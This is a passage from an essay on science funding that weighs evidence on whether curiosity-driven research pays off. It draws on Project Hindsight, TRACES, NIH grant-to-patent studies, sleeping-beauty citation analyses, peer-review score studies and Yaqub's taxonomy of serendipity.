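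Even the science was mostly directed. In 98 per cent of the science events, the researchers seem to have been responding mainly to a practical problem. Science made up 9 per cent of the 710 events, or about 64, so only one or two events, at most 0.3 per cent of the total, came from people who mainly wanted to extend knowledge. Recent science gave engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something in only two cases, the thermal battery and the transistor with its related devices. Otherwise, scientists mostly helped engineers understand and improve what they were already using.

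The engineers used a great deal of basic research, but the teams' rules left out most of it because it was too old. If the earlier weapon had used a cruder form of a technology, the teams traced that technology back only to the time when the earlier weapon was developed, generally after 1945. If not, they went back to about 1945. For science, they accepted some events from as early as 1935, but that still excluded Maxwell's equations and the quantum theory of the 1920s. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events drew on science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation.

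The teams also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way of welding aluminium. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other parts were large and leaky. That is true of a single missile, but many systems relied on the transistor, information theory and inertial guidance, so these advances were probably worth far more than the average event.

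The search was also incomplete. Each team had about three months per system, and the 710 events were perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found. The project's director warned against reading the findings as a rejection of fundamental research. He thought it unlikely that people who knew no quantum mechanics could have invented the transistor.

### TRACES

The Defense Department had circulated its interim results before the final report, and critics soon objected that the teams had not looked back far enough. The NSF then paid for its own study, IIT Research Institute's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). NSF staff worked closely with the researchers, who traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation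 (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

The researchers went back as far as the 1850s. Their history of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. The number of events peaks in the 1930s, and the history ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers began using ferrites.

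Across the five innovations, the researchers classed about 70 per cent of events as non-mission research, meaning research that was not part of an effort to reach a practical goal. These events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The category corresponds roughly to everything the Hindsight teams called science, so the comparable Hindsight figure is 9 per cent, not 0.3 per cent.

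### Why the two studies disagreed

The time window explains much of the difference. Development of the Hound Dog missile, one of the weapons Hindsight studied, began in 1956. Hindsight's rules usually allowed tracing its technology back only 11 years and its science at most 21. If non-mission research is most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, those rules would have excluded most of it.

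The choice of cases also mattered. The Hindsight teams mostly studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon. The new howitzer, for example, needed only five to seven events, including better steel and a way of welding aluminium. The NSF study covered new kinds of invention, and two of its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly tools for scientists. One would expect such tools to depend more on science than a howitzer does.

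Both sponsors also got an answer that supported their own budgets. The Defense Department had paid for 85 per cent of the Hindsight events, a figure it could use against critics who wanted it to rely on other agencies. The NSF mostly paid for non-mission research, and its study found that innovations began there. The time window and the choice of cases were enough to produce these results without anyone falsifying anything.

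Both results can be true. Recent undirected research may add little to the next version of a missile, even though the missile depends on a large stock of older undirected research. A funder choosing its next grants cares about what new research will add, which is closer to what the Hindsight teams measured. But their window was too short to capture research that takes 25 years to become useful.

Neither study can establish the frequency premise, which concerns the share of undirected research that proves useful. Both began with successes, so they estimate how much of the useful research was undirected. The same estimate is compatible with very different success rates. Suppose 100 projects contributed to useful technologies and 70 of them were undirected. If funders had supported 900 undirected projects and 100 directed ones, about 8 per cent of the undirected projects would have succeeded,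 against 30 per cent of the directed ones. If they had supported 300 undirected projects and 700 directed ones, the rates would be 23 per cent and 4 per cent.

### Comroe and Dripps

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in *Science*. Of the articles they identified as essential to later clinical advances, 41 per cent were not clinically oriented when the work was done, and 62 per cent came from basic research. The first figure is more relevant to curiosity-driven research, though people often quote the second in support of it. Even if every article without a clinical orientation was basic, at least 21 per cent of the essential articles were both basic and clinically oriented. Researchers doing this use-inspired basic work could presumably have given an impact story.

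Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study and concluded that, as reported, it was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then designed their own method for neonatal intensive care, the treatment of very sick newborn babies. They surveyed experts to choose five of the most important advances, and used publication databases to find and classify the research behind them. Between 2 and 21 per cent of that research was basic, and the lag was about 17 years.

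Grant and colleagues warned that their method had serious limitations and that readers should not make too much of the numbers. They studied only one branch of medicine, and basic research may matter less there than elsewhere. Their low figure therefore does not refute the original 62 per cent, but it shows how much such percentages depend on the field and the method. These percentages matter in practice because people use them to defend funding decisions. British research councils raised the share of their civil research spending that went to basic research from 42 per cent in 1991/92 to 61 per cent in 1998/99. Grant and colleagues doubted that Comroe and Dripps had caused the increase, but noted that people often used their arguments to defend it.

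### What became of 101 promises

For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and her co-authors searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading basic science journals and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had come of that research by October 2002.

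Researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in at least one published randomised trial, which assigns treatments by chance. For 19 of them, at least one trial had a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors were using only one of those extensively for its licensed purpose. The licensing rate was therefore about 5 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

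Each of the 101 articles named a use for its discovery, so each came with at least a short impact story. These stories had convinced the editors of a leading journal, but they rarely came true within about two decades. This supports the view that nobody can forecast the benefits of basic research very well. The figures don't measure how often undirected research pays off, because the study covered only research with a named use and would not have counted a discovery that later proved useful for something else. They also don't show that research with an impact story does worse than research without one, because there was no comparison group.

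In *Materializing research promises* (2004), Ioannidis discussed two explanations for the low rate. Many scientists blamed the people who were supposed to turn discoveries into treatments. He thought it was also possible that basic scientists had made premature claims, based on studies of one or a few biological pathways in diseases that involve dozens or hundreds of genes. If the first explanation is right, funders could get more from existing discoveries by paying for development, but if the second is right, most of the promised treatments would have failed anyway.

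Industry involvement was the best predictor of progress. When an article had an author who worked in industry, the technology reached clinical testing about eight times as fast, though the true factor could be anywhere from 3 to 19. Companies may also have joined the projects that were already the most promising. Ioannidis inferred that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start and seldom pick up discoveries by independent academics. If so, a useful undirected discovery can remain unused because nobody has both the money and the motive to develop it.

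### Grants and patents

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat looked for patents linked to 365,380 grants, nearly all of those the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4 per cent of the grants led directly to a patent that acknowledged them, but 31 per cent produced research that a private company's patent cited.

A patent is not yet a useful product, so they also looked at patents on marketed drugs. Fewer than 1 per cent of grants led directly to such a patent, and 5 per cent produced an article cited in one.

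They then compared basic with applied grants, using several rough tests because there is no agreed definition of basic research. Private patents cited research from 35 per cent of the grants that mentioned a disease and 30 per cent of those that did not. Grants for work related to human patients did about as well as other grants. Grants for projects that researchers had proposed themselves did about as well as those that answered a specific call from the NIH, although the NIH calls led to slightly more drug patents. Even research on simple organisms such as bacteria did almost as well as research on animals closer to humans.

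Li and colleagues concluded that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research by this measure, which should surprise people who doubt its value. They also found little evidence for the claim by some of its defenders that it is much more productive.

A citation in a patent is weak evidence that the inventor needed the research. Applicants cite articles partly for legal reasons and may cite more than they used. Research can also help inventors without being cited, for example by training people whom companies later hire, or by informing another article that the patent does cite. Economists now use these citations as their standard large-scale measure of how science reaches industry, but they accept that the measure is incomplete.

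The grants were also not purely for curiosity-driven research. The NIH exists to improve health, and expert reviewers screen its applications. A grant that mentions no disease may still have come with a good explanation of why the work mattered for medicine, as the Northwestern grant for CRISPR research did. The results therefore suggest that a health agency loses little by funding research with no immediate clinical use. They provide much less evidence about what would happen if the agency stopped asking why the research mattered.

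### Longer chains

Some research reaches inventors only through other research. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) therefore followed citations among 32 million research articles and 4.8 million American patents. They found that a chain of citations connected 80 per cent of articles cited at least once to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents to an earlier article. The typical distance was two to four citations.

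The figure of 80 per cent supports the frequency premise less strongly than it seems to, because a chain of citations can exist without much influence passing along it. Suppose that ten articles cite a given article and ten more cite each of those, which makes 100 articles at the second step. If patents cite 1 per cent of articles at random, there is a 63 per cent chance that they cite at least one of the 100. At the third step there are 1,000 articles, and a connection is almost certain. The figure also leaves out articles that nobody ever cited. The study does show that most science is not cut off from technology. It also shows that articles which patents cite directly tend to have more influence within science, so usefulness and scientific importance often go together.

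### Project Retrosight

Patents miss many of the benefits of medical research, such as better treatment guidelines. In *Project Retrosight*, Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2011) aimed to capture these wider effects through detailed case studies. They examined 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke that funders in Australia, Canada and Britain awarded between 1989 and 1993.

SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and innovation policy, reports that over 15 to 20 years basic research had more effect on other research, while clinical research did more for society. This may be compatible with the finding that basic and applied grants have similar patent records, because a clinical trial can change how doctors treat patients without leading to a patent, and basic research may need longer than 20 years to pay off. Li and colleagues likewise found that grants unrelated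 to patients kept gaining links to drug patents after the other grants' links had levelled off.

The researchers also found that clinical scientists who had thought through how their work might reach patients tended to have more effect outside science, and they advised funders to encourage this. This is the most direct evidence here for impact stories, but it is weak. With 29 grants, a few unusual cases could produce the pattern, and scientists whose work is already close to use will find it easier to describe a path to patients. The finding also concerned clinical researchers, so it does not show that Mojica would have done better by thinking about medicine.

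### How far the counts support the frequency premise

No study here measured everything the frequency premise requires. Expected return is *pv/c*, and even the studies that followed research forward estimated only something like *p*. They did not value the successes or compare the return with what the same money would have earned elsewhere. None of them isolated research that scientists chose purely for its interest.

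In biomedicine, a large, expert-reviewed portfolio that includes basic research regularly contributes to useful inventions, and its basic grants do about as well as its applied ones at producing patents. This evidence supports Bush's modest claim that some fraction of basic research would prove useful, but not the stronger claim that research pays off more often when nobody asks about its use.

The counts also show why size matters for a funder who relies on a portfolio story. If each of 40 undirected projects independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 87 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the probability falls to 33 per cent. Of the 101 promises, about 5 per cent came true if a licence counts as success, and about 1 per cent if only wide use does. A national research agency with thousands of grants can be confident of some successes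 at either rate, but a small funder cannot.

### How long the payoffs took

The Hindsight teams found that directed basic research reached weapons development about nine years after the original idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. The second figure comes from very few events, and the project's short time window would have excluded the slowest ones. Still, the other studies suggest lags of at least a decade, and often two or three decades.

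These lags depend heavily on which early research a historian treats as the beginning. The lag for genome editing, for example, halves if we start from Mojica's paper instead of Ishino's first observation of the repeats. The figures also cover only successes. A funder who reads that a treatment took 17 years should not expect the same of a typical project, since most never pay off.

Studies that follow research forward can instead undercount successes, because they have to stop at some point. A 20-year study of the 1989 experiments that delivered mRNA into cells would have counted them as failures. In the study of 101 promises, though, few technologies that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years did so later. Late successes like mRNA vaccines may therefore be uncommon.

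The table lists the lags from these studies and from the cases in earlier sections. None of them is from machine learning, where researchers can often test an idea in days and need no clinical trials.

| Field | Counted from | Counted to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, directed basic research | Original idea | Use in developing a weapon | About 9 years |
| Weapons, undirected basic research | Original idea | Use in developing a weapon | 20 years or more in some cases |
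| Five civilian innovations | Peak of non-mission research | Innovation | 20 to 30 years |
| Neonatal intensive care | Underlying research | Clinical advance | About 17 years |
| Genome editing | First report of the repeats, 1987 | First approved treatment in the US, 2023 | 36 years |
| Genome editing | Mojica's paper on bacterial immunity, 2005 | First approved treatment in the US, 2023 | 18 years |
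| mRNA vaccines | Practical method of making mRNA, 1984 | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | 36 years |
| mRNA vaccines | Way to prevent inflammation, 2005 | COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | 15 years |
| Cryptography, RSA | Fermat's theorem, before 1665 | Cocks's note, 1973 | More than 300 years |
| Cryptography, attack on SIDH | Kani's theorem, 1997 | Successful attack, 2022 | 25 years |

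## How often do contemporaries overlook valuable research?

If scientists often fail to see the value of work in their own field, a funder who reads an impact story will probably do no better. Citation records show how often scientists ignore a paper for years before citing it, and grant records show how well reviewers' scores predict what a project later produces.

### Sleeping beauties

Anthony van Raan, who evaluates research at Leiden University by counting citations, often met scientists who said their papers had been ignored so far because the work was ahead of its time. He called this the "Mendel syndrome", after Gregor Mendel, whose discoveries in plant genetics went unrecognized for 34 years. To check such claims, *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) searched about 20 million articles for papers that go almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attract attention.

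Under van Raan's definition, a paper sleeps for five to ten years, averaging at most one citation a year (deep sleep) or between one and two (lighter sleep). It then receives more than 20 citations over the next four years. Of the roughly one million articles published in 1988, 48 met this standard after ten years of deep sleep and 311 after ten years of lighter sleep, or about one in 2,800 altogether. By van Raan's formula, doubling the number of later citations required cuts the number of qualifying papers about a hundredfold.

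His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory in fundamental physics. It had no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four. Joseph Polchinski was the first to cite it, having rediscovered the phenomenon himself before a colleague remembered Romans's paper. The neglect may have done physics little harm, since physicists were not ready for the result in 1986 and Polchinski reached it without Romans's help.

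### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan had to choose cut-offs for the length of the sleep and the size of the awakening. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a score that needs neither, called the beauty coefficient. Plot a paper's citations year by year, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. For each year up to the peak, take the gap between the line and the actual citations, and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The coefficient *B* is the sum:

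*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ)

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line in that year.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 citations in its first five years. The line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, and *B* is 12. If the paper had instead received 0, 1, 1, 2 and 8 citations, the gaps would be 0, 1, 3, 4 and 0. The 4 is divided by that year's 2 citations, so *B* is 6. *B* is 0 for a paper whose citations rise along the line or peak in the first year.

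Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers published since 1900. They found no gap in the scores between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1 per cent score above 33 and the top thousand above about 318, so the invented paper would not stand out. To test whether chance could produce high scores, the researchers randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, making sure that no paper cited a later one. The highest score after shuffling was 30, whereas with the real citations one physics paper scored 1,722.

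### Why the estimates differ

Van Raan thinks sleeping beauties are rary, while Ke and colleagues call them "far from exceptional". They disagree less than it seems, because Ke and colleagues mean that delayed recognition comes in every degree, not that extreme cases are common. As *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out, anyone who uses their score to count sleeping beauties must still decide how high a score is high enough.

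Estimates of how many papers are "sleeping beauties", little cited at first and much more later, depend heavily on the definition. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) covers 989,205 physics papers that had no citations in their first five years. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) uses a definition that allows a few early citations, and estimates that about one in a thousand little-cited papers will become sleeping beauties.

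Estimates also depend on the years and fields a study covers. Van Raan looked for sleeps of up to ten years, but many of the top papers in the longer study woke more than 50 years after publication. Researchers who search a single field also miss cases. Three of the 15 highest-scoring papers appeared in the journal *Physical Review* but did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from the same publisher's physics journals. Scientists also publish far more papers each year than they did a century ago, so an old paper can gain citations simply because more people are writing.

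On any of these definitions, a scientist whose paper nobody cites has little reason to think that it is ahead of its time.

### What wakes them

Physics, chemistry and mathematics produce the most sleeping beauties, though Ke and colleagues also found many in medicine, statistics and the social sciences. The highest-scoring paper, published in 1906, is about adsorption, the way molecules in a solution stick to a surface. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Even work by famous scientists can be overlooked. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper questioning whether quantum mechanics is complete is also on the list, and its citations did not rise sharply until 1994.

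Overlooked papers are often discovered by people in another field. For about 80 per cent of the top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Hardly anyone noticed Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted his data as a standard test for methods of finding communities. This counts against the target premise, because it suggests that the benefit of important but overlooked research often goes to a field other than the one that paid for it.

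### Citations and usefulness

A late burst of citations shows that scientists found a paper useful for writing other papers, but it may have no practical use, as with Romans's paper on supergravity. Mentions in patents are closer to evidence of practical use. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, van Raan linked the late citations of 16 per cent of sleeping beauties in physics to such mentions.

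A long period with few citations does not prove neglect either. Scientists often use a standard method without citing the paper that introduced it, and the high-scoring papers in statistics include those behind common tools such as Fisher's exact test. Some neglected work also fails to qualify as a sleeping beauty. Karikó's 2005 paper, for example, may have had slightly too many early citations to meet van Raan's definition.

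The most serious gap in the evidence is the papers that were never recognized. Ke and colleagues started with 35.2 million papers but excluded the 12.8 million that had no citations. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". He is probably right about most of them, but citation counts cannot distinguish a worthless paper from a valuable one that nobody has found yet. Sleeping beauties are papers that were overlooked and later recognized, so we cannot use them to estimate how many valuable papers are still overlooked.

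They are also papers that somebody managed to write and publish. A funder's mistakes come earlier and may leave no paper to rediscover.

### Do review scores predict results?

Panels of scientists score grant applications to the NIH, which converts each score to a percentile, with 0 the best. The NIH's institutes then mostly fund applications in percentile order until the money runs out.

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* cites several studies that found that peer review predicts later impact. In one of them, published in 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent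 fewer patents. So the reviewers learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from the applicants' records.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more cited half would have a better score than a random grant from the less cited half about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

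The narrower range explains part of the disagreement, since it is easier to tell a strong application from a weak one than to rank the strong ones. The two groups also asked different questions. Even in the narrower sample, each extra percentile point on the score went with about ten fewer citations. A grant at the 15th percentile had about 96 fewer on average than one at the 5th, which is a large difference given that half of all grants had fewer than 128. But grants with the same score varied so much that the score is of very little use for predicting how often any one grant will be cited. Following the scores therefore gains a good deal for a national agency that funds thousands of grants, but almost nothing for a small funder choosing between two good applications.

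Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers pick out the best fifth of applications, and that the NIH then choose among these by lottery or by its own priorities. *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery at greater length, and the Health Research Council of New Zealand already used one for some of its grants. Reviewers would still have to decide which applications enter the lottery, but they would no longer have to rank those applications precisely.

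Neither analysis includes rejected applications. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects the most promising work, because better scores went with more highly cited papers even at the top of the scale. But they also found that applications with scores worse than 50, which NIH officials funded only as rare exceptions, tended to do better than their scores predicted. Panels evidently missed some good projects that officials with discretion could spot.

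### The penalty for risk

A panel could predict citations fairly well on average and still reject the long shots that matter most to the argument from unforeseen payoffs. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for this bias in 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015. They could not see rejected applications, so they examined which existing grants were renewed (about 45 per cent). They measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the earlier period, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

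| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no comparable NIH grant covers | 4.0 points lower |

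Grants that combined topics in ways new to medicine as a whole were renewed more often, by about as much as risky grants were renewed less often. Reviewers therefore seem to like new ideas, as long as they look likely to work.

Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since a public agency should not fund every long shot, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think this one is too large. First, it tends to be greater for new investigators and novel research, where reviewers know least about what a success would be worth and so have the most to learn by taking a chance. Second, among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally produced papers that patents cited more. One would expect this if panels held risky work to a higher standard, because only the best of it would be renewed.

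These are associations, and the measures of risk are open to question. In a newer abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice the scientist makes beforehand, but they infer it from the results. A grant that led to one excellent paper and one very poor one counts as risky, although the poor paper may just have been poor work. Some investigators may also not have applied for renewal. But the true penalty could be larger than the estimate, because the data leave out projects that produced no papers and applicants whom reviewers initially rejected.

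### If the NIH had been smaller

In September 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Bhaven Sampat published a study in *Science* that used review scores to examine what would have been lost if the NIH's budget had been smaller. The American government was then proposing to cut that budget by nearly 40 per cent. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, they identified the grants from 1980 to 2007 that ranked in the bottom 40 per cent of those funded, and looked for links to 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. All the drugs were small molecules with a new active ingredient.

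Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) reports that 40 drugs had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH funding, and that for 14 of them the funding came from a lower-ranked grant. Patents for 331 drugs cited NIH-funded research, and patents for 286, just over half of all the drugs studied, cited research funded by lower-ranked grants.

The last figure is less striking than it sounds. If four in ten NIH-funded articles came from the lower-ranked grants, a drug whose patents cited four NIH-funded articles at random would have an 87 per cent chance of citing at least one from those grants. The actual share was 286 out of 331, or 86 per cent. Because a single patent citation is weak evidence, the researchers also counted drugs with a patent that drew at least a quarter of its citations from the lower-ranked research, and found 65, or 12 per cent. They may have missed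 other benefits, because they did not cover vaccines, gene therapies or research that reached a drug only through other research.

The study gives some idea of how well panels can identify the grants that will lead to drugs. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* reports no sign that the linked research was of lower quality, and Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that the drugs linked to it were no less valuable. The lower-ranked grants also contributed to 14 of the 40 directly linked drugs (35 per cent), close to their share of the funding. With so few drugs, this is only a hint that a low rank did not prevent a grant from being useful, but it suggests that some of the applications just below the real cut-off would have been useful too.

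Rejection might not have stopped that work, and this bears on the exclusion premise. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an estimate that winning an NIH grant adds only about one publication over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere.

### Would reviewers do better without the impact question?

Reviewers clearly make mistakes, and probably too many at the expense of risky work. But these studies do not show whether reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they stopped asking about impact, because none compared panels that asked about it with panels that did not. The NIH tells its reviewers to consider a project's significance along with its originality, methods, investigator and institution, and the final score does not show which of these caused a mistake.

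Several likely causes have nothing to do with impact. Fang and colleagues note that an application usually has too few reviewers for a precise score. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) blame the averaging of scores, because novel ideas seldom get high marks from every reviewer. An application with scores of 10, 10 and 4 out of 10 averages 8 and loses to one with three scores of 8.5, even though two reviewers thought it outstanding. An agency could correct this by giving more weight to high scores, while still asking about impact. Reviewers also tend to favour projects that look feasible, which counted against Karikó. Mojica's editors mostly doubted that his paper was original.

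Dropping the question of what a success would be worth could even worsen the bias against risk. In the expression *pv/c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of a success and *c* is the cost, a risky project has a low *p* and can compete only through a high *v*. Reviewers who aren't allowed to consider *v* can judge only by the chance of success and the cost, which usually favor the safe project. They could consider a project's value to science instead of its practical use, as Polanyi wanted, but that is also a forecast.

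The best argument on the other side is that the demand for impact stories does its harm before any reviewer sees an application, because scientists choose projects they can easily justify. In a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, 78 per cent said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Many wanted to be more ambitious or to test ideas that others thought unlikely to succeed. But their answers covered all of the agencies' demands, including quick and reliable results, so the survey does not show how much of the harm comes from having to explain how the work will be useful.

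An experiment could separate these effects. In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay called for randomised trials of changes to NIH peer review and for a study of the agency's records on unfunded applications, which outsiders seldom see. To test the impact question, an agency could tell some randomly chosen panels to ignore the expected use of the research, and announce this before scientists apply. It could then follow every project that either group of panels funds, including the failures.

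## Do goal-directed programmes also make unplanned discoveries?

Research with a practical goal also produces the kind of surprises that defenders of curiosity-driven research often cite. Danisco, for example, studied CRISPR because viruses were infecting its yoghurt cultures. If directed programmes produce as many surprises as undirected research, a funder who wants surprises has no special reason to pay for undirected work, and could ask every applicant for an impact story without getting fewer of them.

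### Four types of serendipity

In *Serendipity: Towards a Taxonomy and a Theory* (2018), Ohid Yaqub of the University of Sussex sorted discoveries by whether the researchers were trying to solve a particular problem and by which problem the discovery solved. He took many of his examples from the archive of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who collected stories of serendipity for decades.

In Walpolian serendipity, researchers work on one problem and solve another. Yaqub named it after Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754. In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation when he found that yeast extract could ferment sugar without whole cells. His discovery founded the study of enzymes.

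In Mertonian serendipity, researchers solve the problem they were working on, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat before he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

Bushian serendipity, named after Vannevar Bush, occurs when researchers with no particular problem in mind solve an existing one. In 1879 Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands. He had made saccharin, an artificial sweetener.

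In Stephanian serendipity, named after the economist Paula Stephan, the discovery comes before the problem. In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that the broken glass held together because a dried film coated the inside. He later heard about people injured by flying glass in car accidents and used the film to make safety glass.

The Walpolian and Mertonian types both come from targeted research. Goodyear's case gives no reason to avoid targets, since he could have truthfully told a funder his goal and been wrong only about the method. The boundary between targeted and untargeted research is also blurred. A sugar import company set up and maintained Fahlberg's research programme, so his discovery could count as a success for either.

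Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research. But he cannot say how common each type of serendipity is, because he required only that his examples be plausible, and Merton thought many of the anecdotes were exaggerated or legendary. Yaqub also points out that a few discoveries that much later work depends on could matter more than many small ones. If most of those few came from untargeted research, the traditional argument for basic research would regain much of its strength.

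Yaqub thinks errors are one of several things that make serendipity possible. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light while keeping the other lighting constant. Two less careful researchers, Kelner and Dulbecco, sometimes left their samples near a window and discovered that daylight greatly changes the survival rate. This fits Bedessem and Ruphy's view that loosely controlled experiments leave more room for surprises. However, a curiosity-driven laboratory can be untidy too, and Yaqub worries that pressure for efficiency suppresses useful errors. A programme with a deadline may well be under more of that pressure.

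### The antenna at Bell Labs

In 1959 Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built a large horn-shaped antenna at Holmdel, New Jersey, for work on NASA's Echo I communication satellite, according to the Nobel Prize's *Robert Woodrow Wilson*. Engineers bounced radio waves off the Echo balloons and later used the antenna with Telstar, the first satellite that actively relayed signals. Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, says the waves reflected from the balloons were so weak that the engineers had to eliminate all possible interference.

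Two radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, later adapted the antenna to measure radio noise from sources such as the Milky Way. The IEEE Council on Superconductivity's *Robert Woodrow Wilson* reports that they chose a wavelength of about 7 centimetres, where they expected hardly any signal from space, so any remaining noise should have come from the equipment or its surroundings. Instead they heard a steady hiss from every part of the sky, day and night. They spent a long time ruling out faults and other sources of noise. Nokia (2024) dates the discovery to 20 May 1964.

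Penzias and Wilson could not explain the hiss until they contacted other physicists. About two decades earlier, George Gamow had predicted that radiation from the beginning of the universe should still fill space. In his Nobel lecture, Wilson (1978) called this radiation one of the most powerful aids to understanding the structure and dynamics of the universe. Yaqub counts the discovery as serendipitous because Penzias and Wilson did not know about the prediction. Physicists also found the Higgs boson decades after it was predicted, but that discovery was not serendipitous because they had built their search around the prediction.

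The satellite programme provided a sensitive receiver that astronomers might have struggled to justify on their own. Penzias and Wilson found the radiation because they expected almost no noise and kept looking for the cause when they detected some. But they were doing basic research at the time. A funder who supported only communications projects would have paid for the antenna but might have refused to let astronomers use it. The case therefore supports combining directed programmes with some freedom to use their equipment for other purposes.

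The discovery also had no obvious commercial use for a telephone company. Yaqub argues that results like this strengthen Nelson and Arrow's case for public funding, because a firm cannot profit from results that are useful only to others.

### A heart drug with another use

According to Yaqub, in the mid-1990s Pfizer was developing the drug now called Viagra to treat angina, chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. Clinical trials showed that the drug did little for angina but could treat erectile dysfunction. Pfizer changed the drug's purpose and did most of the further development itself.

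This programme was clearly directed at a particular disease, which Pfizer hoped its compound would treat. Its impact story was good enough to justify expensive trials but wrong about who would benefit. Asking for an impact story didn't prevent the discovery, because the company was free to abandon its original aim when the evidence changed.

Trials make this kind of discovery easier because staff follow the volunteers closely and record effects other than the one they hope to see. Yaqub gives a similar example from hospital care, where a nurse noticed that babies with jaundice recovered faster near a sunny window. Light is now a standard treatment. He suggests that she noticed partly because nurses routinely observe patients and report what they see. Pfizer also had the money and the motive to develop an unexpected result.

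Yaqub distinguishes Viagra from drugs that gained a second use after doctors had started prescribing them. In 1947 a doctor gave a patient a new antihistamine for hives. The patient later mentioned not feeling dizzy or sick on the ride to the appointment, and the drug became a treatment for motion sickness under the name Dramamine. Yaqub classes this as Bushian serendipity because nobody was searching for anything. But prescribing a drug for hives is not curiosity-driven research, so some examples of "untargeted" discovery give no support to funding scientists to follow their curiosity.

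### What 90,000 NIH grants led to

In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) measured how often research departs from its funder's aims. They examined 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and about 716,000 papers that came from them. Because several grants can contribute to the same paper, this gave them about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

The NIH labels each grant with categories such as "breast cancer", "genetics" or "clinical research", but it does not label the resulting papers. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning program on the summaries of labelled grants, tested it on grants they had held back, and used it to label the papers. They called a paper's category unexpected if the grant did not have it. For example, if a grant is labelled "cancer" and "breast cancer", and a resulting paper is labelled "cancer", "breast cancer"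 and "genetics", one of the paper's three categories is unexpected.

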